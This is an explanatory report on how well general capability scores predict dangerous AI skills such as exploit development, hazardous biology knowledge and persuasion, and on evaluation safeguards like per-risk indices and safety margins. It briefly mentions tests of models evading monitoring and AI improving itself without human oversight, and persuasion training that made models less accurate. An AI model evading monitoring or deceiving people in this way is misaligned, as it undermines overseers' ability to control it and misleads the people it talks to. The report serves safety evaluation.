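A general score can also fail because its tests have become too easy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows this clearly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave several models the same tests in July 2026, with the companies' outer safeguards switched off where they existed. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

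| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Programming (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score about the same on science and mathematics tests, but Opus 4.8 scores nearly twice as high on ExploitBench. An evaluator who had only the science and mathematics scores might have called the two models similarly safe. That mistake would be mostly due to the tests being too easy to separate the models, since all four models score above 90% on them.

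PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, does much better, ranking the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so the models are unlikely to have seen its tasks in training.

Even so, PortBench scores would not have predicted the gap between the two strongest models on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are 2 points apart on PortBench, which is within the margin of error, but 16.5 points apart on ExploitBench, which is about ten times that gap's standard error. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on the security puzzles, but chance could explain its lead. So two models can be about equal in programming and one cyber skill but differ greatly in another.

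CAISI also estimates overall and cyber capability separately, each from several benchmarks. It found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about 6 months behind overall but only about 4 months behind in cyber. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

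Epoch AI's indices, however, suggest that cyber skills don't closely follow general scores. The best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the general index since January 2026, Epoch AI reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index (Cyber-ECI).

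These comparisons differ on whether cyber skill in open-weight models is ahead of general ability or behind it, though they don't strictly contradict each other because they cover different models and dates. The gap is a few months either way and may depend as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the models, so evaluators can't yet treat it as a fixed correction.

### Four points on the general index

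A general index may rise only slightly when a model passes an important cyber test, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That four-point gain equals less than four months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

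AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the public might not get the same results.

A test that counts only complete success can exaggerate a small improvement. If an attack has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack only 4% of the time. Suppose a four-point rise in the index multiplied the odds of success at each step by 2.3, as it would on a fairly steep benchmark. The model would then get each step right 95% of the time and complete the attack 24% of the time.

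That is a sixfold rise, but still far from success in every run. Either GPT-6 Astra improved at this kind of work by more than its general score suggests, or the range was already near the limit of the older model's ability, so small gains were enough to produce the rise.

Progress on other cyber tests was more ordinary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds of success rose 1.7-fold, about what a four-point rise would produce on a benchmark of average steepness. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5% to 100%, so the test can't measure the full improvement. OpenAI also ran new tests, because models may have read about older flaws during training.

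Lee's subject scores help show how large an ordinary residual is. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering and 164 overall. These subject scores differ from the models' overall scores by 2 to 4 points, which equals about two to three and a half months of progress if a point means roughly the same on each index. The gap between Mythos Preview's cyber lead and its general lead, at 5 or 6 months, would be larger than any of these differences.

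### Hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry

Biology skills look much more predictable from general scores, at least on written tests of older models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared general ability with scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine 12 general benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variance in the general benchmarks.

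They then calculated rank correlations between the capability score and each part of WMDP:

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general ability | Implied residual SD |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.48 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.59 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.51 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations with minus signs because they score the test so that higher means safer. The residual standard deviations are fractions of the overall spread in each kind of knowledge, and are calculated as if the rank correlations were ordinary ones.

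Hazardous knowledge correlated strongly with the overall score, more so than the general benchmarks did with one another (0.675 on average). The amount of computation used in training predicted biology scores slightly better than the overall score did, with a correlation of 0.911.

The sample included both very weak and strong models, which tends to raise correlations. If a group of leading models varied only a third as much in general ability, the same relation would produce a correlation of about 0.52 for biology. A residual SD of 0.48 would then be larger than the spread in biology knowledge that general ability predicted within the group.

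All the models also date from before developers used much RLVR. RLVR probably changes factual knowledge less than other skills, as the small gain on medical questions in Huan and colleagues' experiment suggests. The old correlations may therefore hold better for knowledge of hazardous facts than for the ability to use them.

### From biology knowledge to laboratory work

Knowing facts about a virus is much easier than working with one, so newer tests focus on practical problems. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work, including problems shown in images. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

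This result compares models with people. It doesn't establish that o3 was better at virology than its general scores predicted, because o3 was also one of the strongest models of its time on general benchmarks. To measure how much troubleshooting scores differ from what general ability predicts, researchers would need to compare the two across many models, as Ren and colleagues did for knowledge.

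Trials with human participants are even harder to connect with general scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, but the models' excellent written answers would probably have led someone to expect a much larger benefit.

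Newer models may help biologists more. In Anthropic's protocol-writing trial, biologists made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, as the general-ability assumption predicts. But comparing two models can't show how closely dangerous skills follow general scores, and writing a protocol is different from carrying it out.

General scores don't predict a model's willingness to help, which is separate from its skill. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these results only measure safeguards. To estimate how much a model would help an attacker, evaluators need to measure both its skill and its refusals.

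### Persuasion after special training

Persuasion is the clearest case of a risky skill that developers can improve without a more capable base model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people towards the position the model argued for.

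Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Among models with the same post-training, ten times as much training computation was associated with about 1.6 more percentage points of attitude change. Two versions of GPT-4o, released several months apart, differed by about 3.5 points, which is more than a hundredfold increase in computation would predict.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some models specifically to persuade. In the most effective method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of several replies would be, and the system sent the one rated highest. With this method, a small open model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive.

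The small model is the main worry for evaluators because its general scores and training compute would both have ranked it far below GPT-4o, so a company that exempted weak models from dangerous-capability evaluations would not have tested it.

The study has limits as evidence about RLVR. A computer can't check whether an argument has changed someone's mind, so the training relied on data from real conversations rather than automatic rewards. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasion with training computation rather than a capability index, so the size of the residual on such an index is unknown. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a careful test of factual accuracy might have given some warning.

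### Long tasks and AI research

Capability indices predict METR's time horizons very well. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of the horizon. At a 50% success rate, the line accounts for more than 99% of the variance, though the fit is looser at 80%. On this line, the 50% horizon doubles about every four AECI points.

Some of this accuracy comes from the choice of data. The line covers only Anthropic's models, which improved steadily over time on both measures, and that shared trend raises the correlation. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and capability indices include programming benchmarks. An index should predict skills similar to those it already contains better than it predicts untested skills.

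Among newer models, the original post predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7. METR can't check either figure reliably, because the longest task in its collection takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. It could say only that the early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon above 16 hours.

At an 80% success rate, the tasks are short enough to measure, and the forecast was too high. The post predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, 44% less. However, METR tested the early version, but the AECI score was for the April version. Until METR tests the April version, nobody can tell how much of the miss comes from the difference between versions and how much from a weaker link between the index and long tasks.

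The forecast also changed without any new information about the model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier releases. This changed the scores slightly and lowered the predicted horizons for Mythos Preview by about 16%, to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. An evaluator who relied on such a forecast near a safety threshold would need a margin at least that wide.

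Time horizons are only a partial guide to a model's ability to do AI research. Researchers have to choose which questions to pursue and notice when an experiment is misleading, and well-defined software tasks test little of that. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's research ability mainly from its staff's daily use of the model. No comparably large set of scores links general indices to research skill itself.

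The table below sets out how far each skill has departed from general scores, and how strong the evidence for that estimate is.

| Skill | Main evidence | Size of residual | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Cyber-ECI; GLM-5.3's gains; CAISI's tests | Mythos Preview perhaps 5 to 6 months further ahead than in general ability; nearly zero on older, easier tests | Moderate that a gap exists, weak on its size |
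| Finding software flaws | Counts of recorded flaws; the curl audit | Unknown | Weak |
| Hazardous knowledge | Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models | SD of about 0.5 to 0.6 of the overall spread | Strong for models up to 2024, weak for newer ones |
| Practical laboratory help | Troubleshooting test; trials with people | Not measured | Weak |
| Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | Two versions of one model differed by more than a hundredfold increase in computation would predict | Strong that post-training matters, weak for RLVR |
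| Long software tasks | METR's horizons and the AECI | Very small in past data; one 44% miss, on a different version of the model | Moderate |
| AI research | Staff judgement; no broad comparison | Unknown | Weak |

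## How can evaluations allow for skills that general scores miss?

Testing dangerous skills directly and often is the surest way to catch those that general scores miss, but it is expensive, and some of the tests are already too easy for the best models. Evaluators can partly compensate with a separate index for each kind of risk, wider safety margins and better information about what developers trained a model to do. General scores are still useful because they cost little and can help evaluators identify models that need closer study.

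### Testing after every major training run

A company that uses general scores to decide what to test has no reason to test a model whose score hasn't changed. It could instead test the model after every significant run of reinforcement learning. A run might count as significant if it added a new kind of task or used more than a tenth as much computation as all of the model's earlier reinforcement learning.

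For example, GLM-5.3's score on expert questions gave little sign of how much better the model had become at developing exploits, but a rule based on how models are trained would have required new cyber tests anyway.

The main drawback is time. If each test of a bottleneck skill took two weeks, the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, a company with 20 significant runs a year would need 40 weeks of testing per skill. It could save most of that time by running a quick test of each dangerous skill after every run, and a full test only if the quick score rose or the training covered related tasks. If five of the 20 runs needed the full test, full testing would take 10 weeks per skill.

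The quick test needs enough tasks to detect a change. If a model attempts 40 tasks once each and solves about half, its score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point improvement could easily go unnoticed. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points.

### Finding out what the training covered

Outside evaluators can apply such a rule only if they know how the model was trained. A developer could tell them which kinds of task the reinforcement learning covered, how much computation went into each, and what changed since the previous model. They would then know where to expect the model to do better than its general score predicts.

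Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar record, though its purpose is to check how companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. Companies would log every piece of computing work with its type, the model involved and the data used. One entry in the paper's sample log names a set of reinforcement learning tasks. If companies also recorded the subject of those tasks, evaluators would have much of the information they need.

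Dean and Larsen think companies could game the basic version of their scheme, but that extra checks could limit the error in the amounts of computing to about 6%. It would be harder to check that a company had described its tasks honestly, because it could easily log training on exploits as software engineering.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep this information secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of training tasks are probably just as sensitive. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. A similar agreement could let evaluators study the training tasks in private and publish only their conclusions.

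Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedding evaluators, who could test models that the companies use internally but haven't released. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on), so evaluators would need a summary of the training rather than a raw list of environments.

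Even a complete and honest summary of a model's training can't show that the model lacks a skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. Evaluators therefore have good reason to add tests for the skills a summary mentions, but a skill's absence from the summary is a poor reason to skip testing for it.

### A separate index for each risk

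Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI applies a version of the general index's method to cyber benchmarks alone, which makes a jump in cyber skill much easier to see. Suppose a general index were a simple average of 40 benchmarks, two of them about cybersecurity. If a model improved by 20 points on both and on nothing else, the general index would rise by 1 point, while an average of just those two benchmarks would rise by 20.

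The difficulty is finding enough good tests. Epoch AI had about fifteen cyber benchmarks, many of which a computer can score. Practical laboratory help and persuasion are harder to measure because the best tests involve people, and few models have been tested on the same ones. A biology index would have to rely mostly on written questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

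A risk index can also hide differences between the skills within it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on security puzzles but very differently on exploit development. Evaluators could split the index further, but each part would contain fewer tasks and have a larger margin of error.

### Auditing individual questions

Before evaluators put a benchmark into a risk index, they need to know what it measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit AI research institute, looks for the answer in models' responses to individual questions. It uses a form of item response theory with several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, a standard model of this kind is:

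chance of a correct answer = σ(a₁ × ability 1 + a₂ × ability 2 − d)

Here d is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula. The slopes a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability helps with the question. If a₁ is close to zero and a₂ is large, the question mostly measures the second ability, whatever the benchmark is called.

Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The method had no information about which was which, but it found two main dimensions that matched these categories, and repeated analyses found the same two. These are some of the correlations between the two dimensions and benchmark scores. They leave out the signs, which depend on the direction of scoring:

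| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ usually counts as a safety benchmark, but a model can do badly on it because it loses track of who did what in a story. General reasoning also accounts for about 79% of the variation in WMDP scores (0.89²). An index made from questions like these would therefore add fairly little to a general score, at least for models like the ones in this sample. HarmBench instead measures whether a model will comply with harmful requests, so averaging it with WMDP would mix willingness with knowledge.

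The audit can also find differences within a benchmark. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 questions, 250 are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. These are more closely related to reasoning, while the harmful requests are more closely related to safety. Related methods can help find faulty questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies one such method to 20,986 questions and 114 models, and compares the results with labels for questions whose official answers are wrong or a matter of opinion.

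BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would get a question right, without using that model's answer to that question. Predictions that assumed each model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall were 70% accurate. But plain averages were slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen questions, so BenchMIRT is mostly useful for understanding the tests.

Identifying the most informative questions could also make testing cheaper. Ai2 found that the most informative 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of models' reasoning and safety as the full set. Ai2 acknowledges that a dishonest developer could use the same information to remove the most revealing questions. All 100 models in the study dated from March 2025 or earlier, so questions that distinguished well between them may not distinguish between newer models.

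The method's biggest limit for dangerous skills is that it can find only dimensions on which its benchmarks and models differ. None of the 16 benchmarks involved carrying out a cyber attack from start to finish, so that skill could not have appeared as a dimension.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") starts from a fixed list of abilities instead of finding them in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced it in a paper that the journal *Nature* published in 2026. It works like this:

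1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, using written rules with examples for every level. A rating of 0 means that the question doesn't need the ability at all, and 5 or more means that it needs a great deal. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.
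2. The model under evaluation answers the questions. Its score for each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 scores together form its ability profile.
3. A separate statistical predictor learns from the model's past answers how the 18 ratings relate to success.
4. For a new task, the language model rates the demands, and the predictor estimates the chance that the evaluated model will succeed.

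In a simplified example with four abilities, a model has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The comparison gives a reason for the failure as well as a prediction. The trained predictor in step 3 is more accurate than this comparison.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. They measured the predictor's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. The ADeLe Team reports an average of about 0.80 on tasks that the predictor hadn't seen, with values from 0.73 to 0.85. This was only slightly below the average of about 0.83 for new questions from familiar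 tasks, where values ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.851. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

An ADeLe profile is attractive for safety mainly because it comes from the new model's own answers. The general-ability assumption requires a new model to resemble older ones, but an ADeLe profile doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested. The ADeLe Team also points out that factor analysis finds abilities from differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all the models in a sample share equally.

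The profiles show some effects of training that a single score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding people.

However, 18 broad abilities may miss a narrow skill. Training a model on exploits could make it much better at them without much change in its logic or general knowledge. A predictor fitted to ordinary questions would then underestimate that skill. The published accuracy figures don't cover this problem, because they measure how well the method orders questions for one model, not how well it identifies the more dangerous of two models.

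Zhou and colleagues also did not try to predict success at cyber attacks or weapons work. In the paper's supplement, they describe adding safety-related demands as a promising direction for future research. The ADeLe Team also acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version in March 2025. Evaluators could extend the method by rating each step of a dangerous task and comparing the predictions with real tests. Until someone does that, the method is better for choosing what to test than for ruling out a danger.

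### Setting a safety margin

An evaluator who lets a low general score stand in for a full test needs a margin wide enough to cover the model's likely residual. A simple rule would be to skip the full test only if:

predicted skill + 2.33 × residual SD < danger threshold

Suppose a model's predicted score on a cyber index equals its score on a general index, and the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted cyber scores) have an SD of 3 points. If the danger threshold is a cyber score of 160, a model with a general score below 153 could skip the full test. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a model just below 153 has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. The 7-point margin equals about six months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

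An SD of 3 points is plausible for ordinary residuals, since GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.1's subject scores differed from their overall scores by 2 to 4 points. But Mythos Preview was perhaps 5 to 6 months further ahead in cyber skill than in general ability, which would have used up nearly the whole margin. With a residual SD of 6 points, the margin would be 14 points, or a year of progress.

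The margin also has to be wider if the evaluator has few earlier models to fit the line to. With ten earlier models, and a new one whose general score is two SDs above their average, the multiplier rises from 2.33 to about 3.6, so a residual SD of 3 gives a margin of nearly 11 points. A little under half of the increase comes from extending the line to a model stronger than those used to fit it, as is usual at the frontier. The rest comes from having only ten models.

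General scores also contain errors. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Residuals calculated from published scores already include typical errors of this size, but a model scored on only a few benchmarks would need a wider margin.

A rule based on pretraining loss would need a much wider margin. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but were 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, which is more than 18 months of progress at the pace above. With a margin that wide, the rule would exempt hardly any model of interest.

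A 1% risk for each model can also add up. If 50 exempt models were each at that limit and their residuals were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was dangerous. The rule also shouldn't apply to a model that a developer has trained in the risky field or a closely related one, because its residual is no longer a matter of chance.

### Kaplan's combination of measures

Kaplan would combine pretraining loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are in that work.

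凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside a waiting period suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. During this period, a company would not use a newly trained frontier model to develop stronger AI. The wait would give evaluators time to run slow tests before the model influenced its successors, but it would also delay the company's research.

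The combination fixes the clearest fault in a limit based on loss alone, because the index would show that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5. It also includes direct evidence about what AI is doing inside the company. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

But Kaplan designed the proposal mainly to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. It doesn't replace tests for biological weapons or cyber attacks. Loss and a general index could also both miss the same narrow skill. If two measures each failed to detect a danger 20% of the time, both would fail only 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but adding the second would not help if they always failed in the same cases.

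Companies would also need to agree beforehand on what to do when the measures conflict. Stopping development whenever one score is high will cause more false alarms, but requiring all the scores to be high could let a dangerous model through if one is misleadingly low.

### Why keep general scores?

Automated benchmarks take days and need few experts, so a company can run them on far more versions of a model than it could test in a laboratory trial. Combining many questions also makes their results less noisy. A score from 2,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 8 points for 40 tasks. Real questions often overlap, which reduces this advantage, but a pool that covers many subjects has less overlap than one long test.

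An index can also stay useful after models approach the maximum score on some of its tests. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. An index can add harder benchmarks and keep the same scale if enough models have taken both the old and new tests. It still needs a steady supply of hard tests, which Anthropic found to be scarce when it measured Mythos Preview.

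Another reason to watch general ability is that Morris and colleagues expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely. They expect this because planning a biological attack or a complex cyber attack takes reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together. A model with a very low floor would probably do little harm even if it excelled at a few things.

Suppose an attack has three parts, each needing a different skill, and fails if any part fails. A specialist model that succeeds at one part 95% of the time and at each of the other two 30% of the time would complete the attack about 9% of the time. A model with no outstanding skill that succeeds at each part 60% of the time would complete it about 22% of the time.

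The argument is much weaker when a person works with the model. If a skilled attacker could handle the other two parts reliably, the specialist model would raise the chance of success to 95%, and the more even model only to 60%. Persuasion is another exception, because special training made a small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Morris and colleagues don't test their argument with data, and they accept that tracking the floor alone is not enough. A rising floor is a good reason to test more, but a specialist model may still be unsafe when its floor is low.

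### When direct tests run out

Direct tests of dangerous skills can become so easy that evaluators can no longer use them to estimate an upper limit on what a model can do, as happened with Anthropic's AI research tasks.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath collection. For cyber skills, evaluators could ask a model to find unknown flaws in heavily checked software. A model can't have memorised the answers to such problems, and there are many of them. But experts may need a long time to check a solution, and nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. If a model fails, evaluators can't tell how close it came.

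Evaluators can't write a test for a skill they haven't thought of, but they can at least look for signs that a new model is unlike earlier ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for changes in behaviour on safety benchmarks using person-fit statistics, which measure how well a model's pattern of answers matches the pattern expected from its estimated ability. A model that got many hard questions right but missed easy ones would fit poorly. Running the same check on a wide range of skills could warn evaluators that old correlations may not apply to a new model.

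Evaluators could also estimate how often a model performs unexpectedly by testing skills chosen at random from a long and varied list. If the model did about as well as expected on all 50 skills they chose, they could be 95% confident that its performance would be very different from what they expected on fewer than about 6% of the skills on the list. A dangerous skill that nobody had thought to list could still go unnoticed.
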